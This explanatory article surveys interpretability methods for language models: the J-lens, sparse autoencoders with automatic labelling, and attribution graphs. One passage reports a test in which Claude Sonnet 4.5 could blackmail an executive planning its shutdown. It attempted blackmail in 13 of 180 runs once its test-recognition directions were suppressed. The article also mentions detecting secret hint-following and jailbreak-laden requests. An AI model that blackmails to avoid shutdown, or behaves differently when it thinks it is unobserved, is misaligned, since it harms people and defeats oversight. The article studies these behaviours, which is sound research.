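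The J-space part of a hidden state accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance. To test how much this part matters, the researchers computed a vector for each concept without using the lens. They averaged hidden states from prompts about the concept and subtracted the average over other concepts. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and used each part in swaps. In one task, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The other task used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider.

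| What the researchers swapped | Target among the top five words when naming an item | Target answer first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the naming task and about 10 to 15 per cent in the questions. The naming result is less surprising, because the lens identifies directions that make the model say a word. The questions are a better test, since the model never says the intermediate concept. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space in later layers.

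Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research".

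### Suppressing the strongest directions

If the model uses these directions to reason, removing them should damage its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active lens directions from the hidden state at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens already among the ten most likely outputs, to avoid deleting the word the model was about to output.

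When the removal covered the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Its translations, summaries, analogies, trivia answers and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Its performance on school arithmetic dropped less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because writing them down replaces holding them in the J-space.

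The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but there may be a simpler explanation. The tasks the model still did well on mostly involve choosing between options or copying part of the text, while those it did worse on require it to produce words that aren't in the text. Removing lens directions may make it harder to produce such words, whether or not a task needs much reasoning. Performance fell on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, which fits this explanation.

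### Where the readings are noise

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the top words are noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the readings show concepts that often persist over several positions. After that, the readings show the model's next token.

The lens may fail in the early layers because they are too far from the end for an average derivative to describe, or because they contain nothing the model could put into words. In a relevant experiment that didn't rely on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the hidden state moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

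So something in the model does change at the depth where the readings become clear. The early layers respond gradually, but they may still contain information that a better lens could read.

The J-lens was better than the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps. It did best on all six sets of prompts where the researchers knew which unspoken concept to look for. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and larger on other sets, such as planned rhymes and translations. A J-lens averaged over only ten prompts still beat both alternatives.

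Nanda attributes much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later positions. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" long before that word is a likely next token, so a lens that considers only the next token can easily miss it. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, versions of the J-lens limited to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering such concepts.

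### Concepts that need several tokens

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't show "blackmail" as a concept if the tokenizer splits the word. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, the lens displayed only the fragment "black". A list of words also doesn't show how they are connected, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one fact or three unrelated thoughts.

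Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. The template lens covers about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that stop just before it. The word's vector is the average hidden state at the end of those passages, adjusted for the average over other words. On two-step questions, the template lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. The oracle lens, a relative of natural language autoencoders, trains two additional models to describe a hidden state in short phrases. On the emails, it produced phrases such as "blackmail him by revealing".

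*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which starts from the tokens that the J-lens finds and needs no fixed word list or extra trained models. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. Concept Lens gives the model the prompt together with "black" and other possible first tokens, and the model completes them into candidates such as "black hole".

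The software then computes a vector for each candidate concept. It prompts the model to remember the concept and follows this instruction with a neutral sentence about Paris. It averages the hidden states over selected tokens of that sentence and subtracts the part common to all concepts. Adding the vectors of the separate tokens instead would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. The software compares each concept's vector with the original hidden state after the lens has transformed it.

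To check these vectors, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that each have a single token, such as "airport", and split each into two fragments, here "air" and "port". The vector from the fragments was closest to the J-lens vector of the original word in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The first fragment's vector, or the average of the two fragments' vectors, matched the original word in at most 66.8 per cent of cases.

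The main test used 2,400 prompts, each involving an unspoken concept several tokens long, on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A result counted as a success if the right concept was among the top ten at any layer in the middle band.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Template lens | 21.7% |
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 54.5% |

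Blank and colleagues later proposed the R-lens as an alternative to the J-lens. Most failures came from the search for candidate concepts. When they added the right concept to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model and lens.

A weakness of the search is that the model sees the original prompt while it completes the candidates. Given the prompt and the right first token, it produced the full concept 89.9 per cent of the time. It may therefore be solving the problem again instead of reading the hidden state, so a sensible candidate is not by itself evidence of what the hidden state encodes. That evidence has to come from comparing the candidate with the hidden state, and from interventions. Gong and colleagues report that swapping these vectors moved the models' answers towards those for the replacement concept.

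In another example, a model answered that Noor is the youngest in two nearly identical puzzles, one of which was contradictory. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. This difference would be hard to explain as plausible guessing based on the answer alone, but both puzzles were visible during the search, so the model could have noticed the contradiction then.

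### Replications and doubts

Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over just 25 prompts. They also found that single Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readings of ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might come from a poem. Pushing the hidden states away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls the results preliminary because this kind of steering can also damage a model in other ways.

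*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens on much smaller models, two versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters. The J-lens was worse at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers of the smaller version and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. This is little evidence against the original claims, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst of the three at predicting the next token. They wanted it to find intermediate steps, which the GPT-2 test didn't measure.

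The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where one might expect it to do better. A self-described beginner ran the test on between 30 and 150 passages and notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a reason to test the J-lens on each new model before trusting it, but it is only weak evidence against it.

Nanda expects false readings from the J-lens, and considers it more useful for suggesting what a model might be doing than for confirming it. He is also wary of interventions after which the model writes a long text. In the blackmail test, the emails revealed that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words such as "fake",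 "fictional" and "scenario", it wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

They conclude that the model's silent recognition of the test helped prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing the words. A model that hasn't written "this is a test" will reason differently afterwards, whatever it recognised beforehand. Banning the same words from the output without editing the hidden states would help separate the two explanations.

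In a comment on Nanda's review, one reader describes using the J-lens to detect when a model secretly followed hints in its prompt. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the hidden states revealed more than the text did.

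## Features found by sparse autoencoders and labelled automatically

The J-lens can name a direction only if it corresponds to a word in the model's vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit. They learn directions called features, some of which may stand for a bug in a program or an enthusiastic tone. Researchers usually have a language model write a label for each feature.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

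Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. The leading explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model stores three concepts along these directions:

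| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| bridges | (1, 0) |
| France | (-0.6, 0.8) |
| music | (-0.6, -0.8) |

The first number changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. A text about bridges might have the hidden state (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, -1.2 and -1.2, and if we replace negative values with zero, only "bridges" remains. But a text with 2 units of "bridges" and 1 unit of "France" has the state (1.4, 0.8), with dot products of 1.4, -0.2 and -1.48. Replacing negative values with zero then removes "France" and leaves "bridges" at 1.4 instead of 2. Two numbers can therefore store three concepts this way only if the concepts rarely occur together. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for a great many directions that barely interfere with each other.

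A neuron can also respond to several concepts for reasons other than superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three. In the simplest, a model might store two concepts across two neurons, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, -1). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, but each neuron still responds to both.

### From a hidden state to a few features

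An autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a list of feature activations f, then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

h' = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_d has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases b_e and b_d to minimize

loss = |h - h'|^2 + λ × sum_i f_i

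The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

In the example, the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d are the three directions, and the biases are zero. The state (2, 0) gives f = (2, 0, 0), which rebuilds it exactly. The list (3.2, 1, 1) would also rebuild it, because 3.2 - 0.6 - 0.6 = 2 and the second coordinates cancel. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first list and 0.52 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

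The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. Lowering the activation from 2 to 1.95, for example, adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest activations.

The autoencoder can also lose information. For the text about bridges and France, it gives f = (1.4, 0, 0), and none of these values indicates France.

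In practice, an autoencoder has many more features than the hidden state has numbers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an autoencoder with 65,536 features for the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained several autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million features, too many for anyone to label by hand.

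### Writing and scoring the labels

A label is a second mapping, from a feature to words, and it can be wrong even if the feature itself is good. Most automatic labelling follows a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues developed at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). Researchers later applied it to autoencoder features.

For each neuron, the software collects texts that strongly activate the neuron. GPT-4 reads them with the activation next to each token and writes a short label. A second run of GPT-4 gets only the label and a text, and estimates the neuron's activation at every token. The label's score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activations, so a perfect score is 1.

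OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, whose labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, although asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its labels raised the scores. Bills and colleagues point out that a label describes only what a neuron responds to. A neuron active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

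Even the best-scoring labels did badly in a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that, by their count, scored at least 0.8 (about 0.6 per cent of the total). They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label.

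On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the phrases that fit its label, and the label fit only 50 per cent of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak. Still, the error rate is high enough that nobody should rely on such a label without checking it.

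The original score did not detect these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 per cent, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

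Huang and colleagues also replaced a neuron's activation on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on another prompt, to see whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons had the effect their labels suggested. This may be because a concept is spread over many neurons. A probe that combined 16 neurons with suitable labels predicted whether a phrase fit the label only slightly better than one that combined 16 random ones (0.73 against 0.69, on a measure where 1 is perfect).

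### What the strongest examples leave out

Looking only at a feature's strongest activations can mislead any labeller, human or machine. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, and its 25 strongest activations are all on mentions of a bridge. If only 2,000 of the tokens relate to the bridge, the label "bridge" fits every example the labeller saw but doesn't describe 80 per cent of the feature's activations.

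Labels can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many uses where the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't". Estimating activations token by token tends to favour labels that are too broad. Another method, which Feldhus and Kopf describe as detection, only asks a language model whether a given text would activate the feature. It can expose overly broad labels if the texts include near misses such as "the bus stop".

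Averaging label scores over features can also hide a frequently active feature that makes no sense. Suppose 99 features have good labels and are each active on one token in a thousand, while one feature makes no sense and is active on half of all tokens. A simple average gives 99 per cent good labels. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers this to 0.099 / 0.599, or about 17 per cent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend looking at weighted scores for this reason.

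### A label tested by intervention: the Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024, Anthropic reported the best-known feature, which was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. It was found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has long since replaced. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on text, but the features they found also responded to images.

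The researchers then set this feature to a high value while the model was writing, and Anthropic briefly let the public use the altered model. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The model mentioned the bridge whatever the question, which would be very unlikely if the label were wrong about the feature's effect.

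The experiment is weaker evidence about everyday activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Forcing a feature to a high value doesn't answer this objection, because it tests the same strong activations that produced the label.

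*Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet* reports a broader set of checks on a second feature. According to a summary by ckodser, the feature was active on many kinds of programming error, such as division by zero and adding a string to an integer, but not on typos in ordinary text. Its inactivity on typos rules out the broader label "mistakes". When the researchers raised the feature's activation, the model predicted an error message for correct code.

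### Describing many texts with features

Researchers can describe a collection of texts by running a model with an autoencoder over every text and counting how often each feature is active, or averaging its activation. Comparing two collections is often more informative, because it removes the features common to both. For instance, a researcher could run two chatbots' answers to the same questions through the same autoencoder and list the features whose averages differ most. If a feature labelled "apologies" is active in 30 per cent of one chatbot's answers and 12 per cent of the other's, a person can check the difference by reading a few of the answers.

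If 32,768 features are compared at the 1 per cent significance level, about 328 would appear to differ by chance even if the two collections had the same source. The leading differences therefore need checking on new texts.

Smith and colleagues took harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets. By looking at the features that best separated the two sets, they found that the requests also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have used these differences to tell the sets apart without recognising harm, so the researchers removed them before continuing.

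Other recent studies use the same idea for different comparisons. *At the Edge of Understanding* counts how many additional features become active when a text contains typos, averaged over 50 random sets of typos. Feldhus and Kopf list a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues that had GPT-4o label features for collections such as headlines and Yelp reviews. Anthropic compared features on contrasting prompts while evaluating Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions this as one of several workarounds that had "varying degrees of success".

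One difficulty is the number of activations. A 300-token answer with 128 active features per token produces 38,400 of them, and many concern syntax or individual words.

### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce this to 128 per turn, a turn being one message from the user or the assistant. They average the hidden states of all its tokens and train an autoencoder on the averages:

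h_avg = (1/T) × sum_t h_t

Here T is the number of tokens. Averaging the hidden states gives a different result from averaging the activations, because the ReLU comes between them. Suppose an ordinary encoder computes 3, -1, -1 and -1 for a feature at four tokens. The ReLU turns these into 3, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. If the software averages the hidden states first, the encoder computes 0 and the feature is inactive. A feature with a value of 0.5 at every token stays at 0.5 either way. Averaging first therefore suppresses features specific to one word while preserving those active throughout the turn.

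Using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a large collection of real chatbot conversations, Der and colleagues compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on the hidden states of single tokens, with one trained on hidden states averaged over each conversational turn. The ordinary autoencoder reconstructs the averages less accurately because they differ from single-token states. Its squared error on them was 36 per cent of their squared length, compared with 10 per cent for the turn-averaged autoencoder. On single tokens, the turn-averaged autoencoder had an error of 180 per cent, which is worse than the 100 per cent error from returning zeros.

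Der and colleagues chose one example by hand because it showed a clear contrast. In it, the assistant answers a puzzle with "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95", when the correct answer is 88. Features of the ordinary autoencoder had labels about digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged feature had the label "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". That feature may respond to this type of puzzle whatever the answer. Chatbots often get such puzzles wrong, so the examples given to the labeller would still contain mostly wrong answers. The label therefore does not establish that the model's hidden states register the mistake. Running the same question with the correct answer would test whether the feature responds to the mistake or to the type of puzzle.

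The larger tests used 2,000 new turns. Claude had labelled each feature based on that feature's 25 strongest examples. In the matching test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the labels of the features active on one turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. In two other tests, it judged which list of labels best covered a 24-part summary of the turn. An embedding model also measured how similar the labels were to the parts of the summary.

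The researchers ranked the ordinary autoencoder's features either by total activation over the turn or by highest activation at any token. They did the same for a nested autoencoder, in which half the features must also reconstruct the averages.

| Features | Right turn out of ten | Pairwise wins | Average rank out of five | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
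| Ordinary, by highest | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Ordinary, by total | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, by total | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, by highest | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

Ordinary features were much better for identifying a turn, because a few unusual words are enough to give it away. Turn-averaged features gave the most complete descriptions on all three measures. The figure of 87.9 per cent is flattering, since it includes comparisons with a nested version that lost almost every time. Against ordinary features ranked by their highest activation, turn-averaged features won 79.7 per cent. (*Circuits Updates* gives 77 per cent and asks readers to treat its results as preliminary.)

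The summaries covered content, form, voice and function, properties that turn-averaging is designed to preserve, so the advantage on these measures is unsurprising. The same method came first on every measure, but the other rankings differed. The nested features ranked by total lost more than two thirds of their pairwise comparisons but came within 0.005 of first place on similarity. Another concern is that Claude wrote both the labels and the summaries, and a Claude model did the judging.

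The method also worked on documents about 150 times longer than the average turn in training. For a financial document of 26,920 tokens, only the turn-averaged list included macroeconomics. For a research paper on computer graphics, the turn-averaged list also included "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which Der and colleagues present as an aspect of the paper. The label may be wrong, and tests of completeness hardly penalize wrong labels.

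Since every turn has one short list, researchers can also trace links between the features of different turns.

### Detecting harmful requests

If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a few of them should be enough to detect a concept well, even in unfamiliar texts. Smith and colleagues tested this on harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared features with a linear probe on the hidden states of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

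The task was deliberately difficult. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a passage meant to get around the model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained a harmful one but asked only for its word count. The training set had 4,046 examples. The 3,850 final test examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms.

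The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector based on the single best feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the rebuilt hidden states h' also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe on the originals. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some of the relevant information, as the one in the small example did with "France", in addition to spreading harmfulness over too many features.

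This is strong evidence about one concept in one model. Smith and colleagues say they can't tell why the features failed. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case an autoencoder could be working properly without finding it. They also say the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the probe benefited from data cleaning that the features had made possible.

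Broader tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that detectors based on features sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent improvement. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. They add that newer autoencoders rebuild hidden states more accurately but are not correspondingly more useful for such tasks.

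In March 2025, Smith and colleagues on the DeepMind team announced that they were giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They expected autoencoders to remain useful in some situations, but not to transform the field. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) mentions the decision in arguing that the whole field rests on a flawed assumption, which is a broader conclusion than the team drew.

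### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a check on label scores in which researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia transformers whose trained weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, and the autoencoders rebuilt the hidden states about equally well.

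Even a network with random weights gives every token its own vector, so the word "bridge" leaves a recognisable trace in the hidden states that an autoencoder can find. A label such as "the word bridge" then predicts the activations accurately, even though the pattern comes from the text rather than the network.

A high average score is therefore no evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned. The experiment serves as a control, as Hewitt and Liang's random labels did for probes. It doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless, and some clearly come from learning. For example, a feature that responds to many kinds of programming errors would be hard to explain by individual tokens. Interventions also provide evidence of learning, since raising a feature's activation in a random network wouldn't produce sensible sentences about a bridge.

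### No fixed list of concepts

The features also depend on how many of them the researcher asks for. In its early work on a small transformer, Anthropic described this number as a "knob" for resolution. A larger set makes finer distinctions, so "bridges" might split into "suspension bridges", "bridges in the news" and "the Golden Gate Bridge".

A general feature can also fail to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them, a problem known as feature absorption. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the hidden state for "Paris" contains 1 unit of a "city" direction and 1 unit of a perpendicular "Paris" direction, and every feature's direction must have length 1. Two separate features have a total activation of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the state equally well with an activation of only sqrt(2), or about 1.41. The penalty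 is therefore lower if the "city" feature doesn't activate when the text mentions Paris.

If an autoencoder has a separate "Paris" feature that activates in place of its "city" feature, someone who counts the "city" feature in a set of travel articles will miss every mention of Paris, even though the label looks fine and the model may treat Paris as a city like any other. A larger autoencoder has room for more of these specific features, so the count could fall further with no change in the articles or the model. Researchers who want to compare counts should therefore use the same autoencoder.

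Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption by training smaller sets of features inside larger ones. The smallest set has to rebuild the hidden states by itself, so it needs general features that cover all their cases. Smith and colleagues say this has substantially reduced the problem. But they doubt that current autoencoders come close to finding a model's true concepts, and they aren't sure that a single correct set exists.

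Even very large autoencoders don't find a feature for every concept a model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but according to ckodser, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them among the autoencoder's 34 million features. The absence of a feature therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in feed-forward blocks are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. If so, researchers may not need an autoencoder to find the few parts of a model that mattered for an output. But a short list of neurons is useful only if a person can work out what each one does, which is difficult when neurons are polysemantic.

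### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Defenders of the method can reply that these comparisons test it on the wrong task. A probe can only detect a concept that somebody has already thought of. The researchers already knew they wanted to detect harmful requests, so a method that learns directly from labels should have an advantage. An autoencoder needs no labels and can reveal something unexpected. Nobody would have trained a probe for "ends in brackets" before noticing that the datasets differed in this way.

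Smith and colleagues partly agree. They see the most promise in exploring a model's puzzling failures, and found features helpful for cleaning their data. The reply also fits the results for turn-averaged features, which give an overview of a long text without anyone specifying what to look for.

But autoencoders should be compared with simpler methods for finding unknown concepts too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders at identifying misleading patterns and poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues concede that they could probably have found the formatting differences without an autoencoder, given more time. When the differences are visible in the text, a researcher can also give a language model samples from both collections and ask how they differ. Features should be more useful when the hidden states contain information that isn't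 apparent from the text, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Researchers continue to build and use autoencoders. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, even as its interpretability team moved towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable progress on practical problems. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features and their labels, now hosts autoencoders for newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. A good test of the claim about unknown concepts would be to plant a hidden property in a dataset or model and see whether people with access to features find it sooner than people with only the text.

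## Attribution graphs: explaining one prompt, and the step to all prompts

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active on a text, but not how one feature leads to another or to the answer. Attribution graphs are meant to fill in those steps for one prompt at a time. The nodes are mostly features and input tokens, and each edge shows how strongly one node pushed a later one up or down.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. The second paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might simply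 have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

### A substitute with readable parts

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives a block's input and predicts the block's output. It therefore replaces a step of the computation. The features at layer l read the hidden state x_l:

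a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the block at layer l adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

y'_l = sum over k ≤ l of W_dec,k→l a_k

Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions plus a sparsity penalty. Models often amplify the same concept layer after layer, and a feature that writes to many layers can represent this amplification as one node. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but they can leave out steps that the model takes.

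The substitute is a rough copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders on 18L, a research model with 18 layers. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the substitute predicted the same next token as 18L on half of the test prompts. They left out prompts where 18L predicted the wrong token or gave its prediction a probability above 80 per cent, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for 18L and 21.7 per cent for Haiku, whose transcoder had 30 million features.

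Some of these features may correspond to one or a few existing neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". In a case study on Gemma 3 4B, the strongest examples for three features were all the word "red". One matched a single neuron, and four neurons were enough to reconstruct each of the others.

To study one prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position as "error nodes", which have no label and no inputs. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the normalisation factors from the original model and hold them fixed. The substitute's output on that prompt then equals the model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

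### Edges, influence and pruning

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between them. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. Here is an invented example for a feature that makes the model say "Austin":

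| Input to "say Austin" | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| say a capital | 3 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| Dallas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Error node | | | -2 | 20% |

The feature's value before the threshold is 6. The shares ignore signs, so an input that works against "Austin" also counts as influence. If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", it also has an indirect influence of 0.5 × 40 = 20 per cent, for a total of 30. The software adds up routes of every length like this, with A as the matrix of shares:

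B = A + A² + A³ + ...

It then removes nodes with little influence on the output. The default setting keeps roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, which retain about 80 per cent of the influence. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The completeness score is the share of inputs to nodes, weighted by influence, that come from something other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt. In a representative graph for 18L, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors can enter at every step, so two steps that are each 80 per cent complete trace only 64 per cent of the influence.

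### Where people do the mapping

The researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so they then group features by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts, which suggests the model uses both a two-step route and a more direct association.

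The right grouping depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the word's first letter, D, matters in that prompt. A group called "Michael Jordan" includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers tried clustering the features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

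Feature labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where people know every right answer. While studying addition, the researchers thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They noticed the mistake only after plotting the feature's activity over all sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers can't check a "Texas" feature this way, because they can't plot its activity over every possible text.

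Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*) used GPT-5 mini to do the grouping. They compared its groups with those people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. They then gave a language model only a group's description and asked it to pick which five of ten texts activate that group. It was right 81.8 per cent of the time for human groups, 81.7 per cent for automatic groups of similar size, and 54.7 per cent for random groups.

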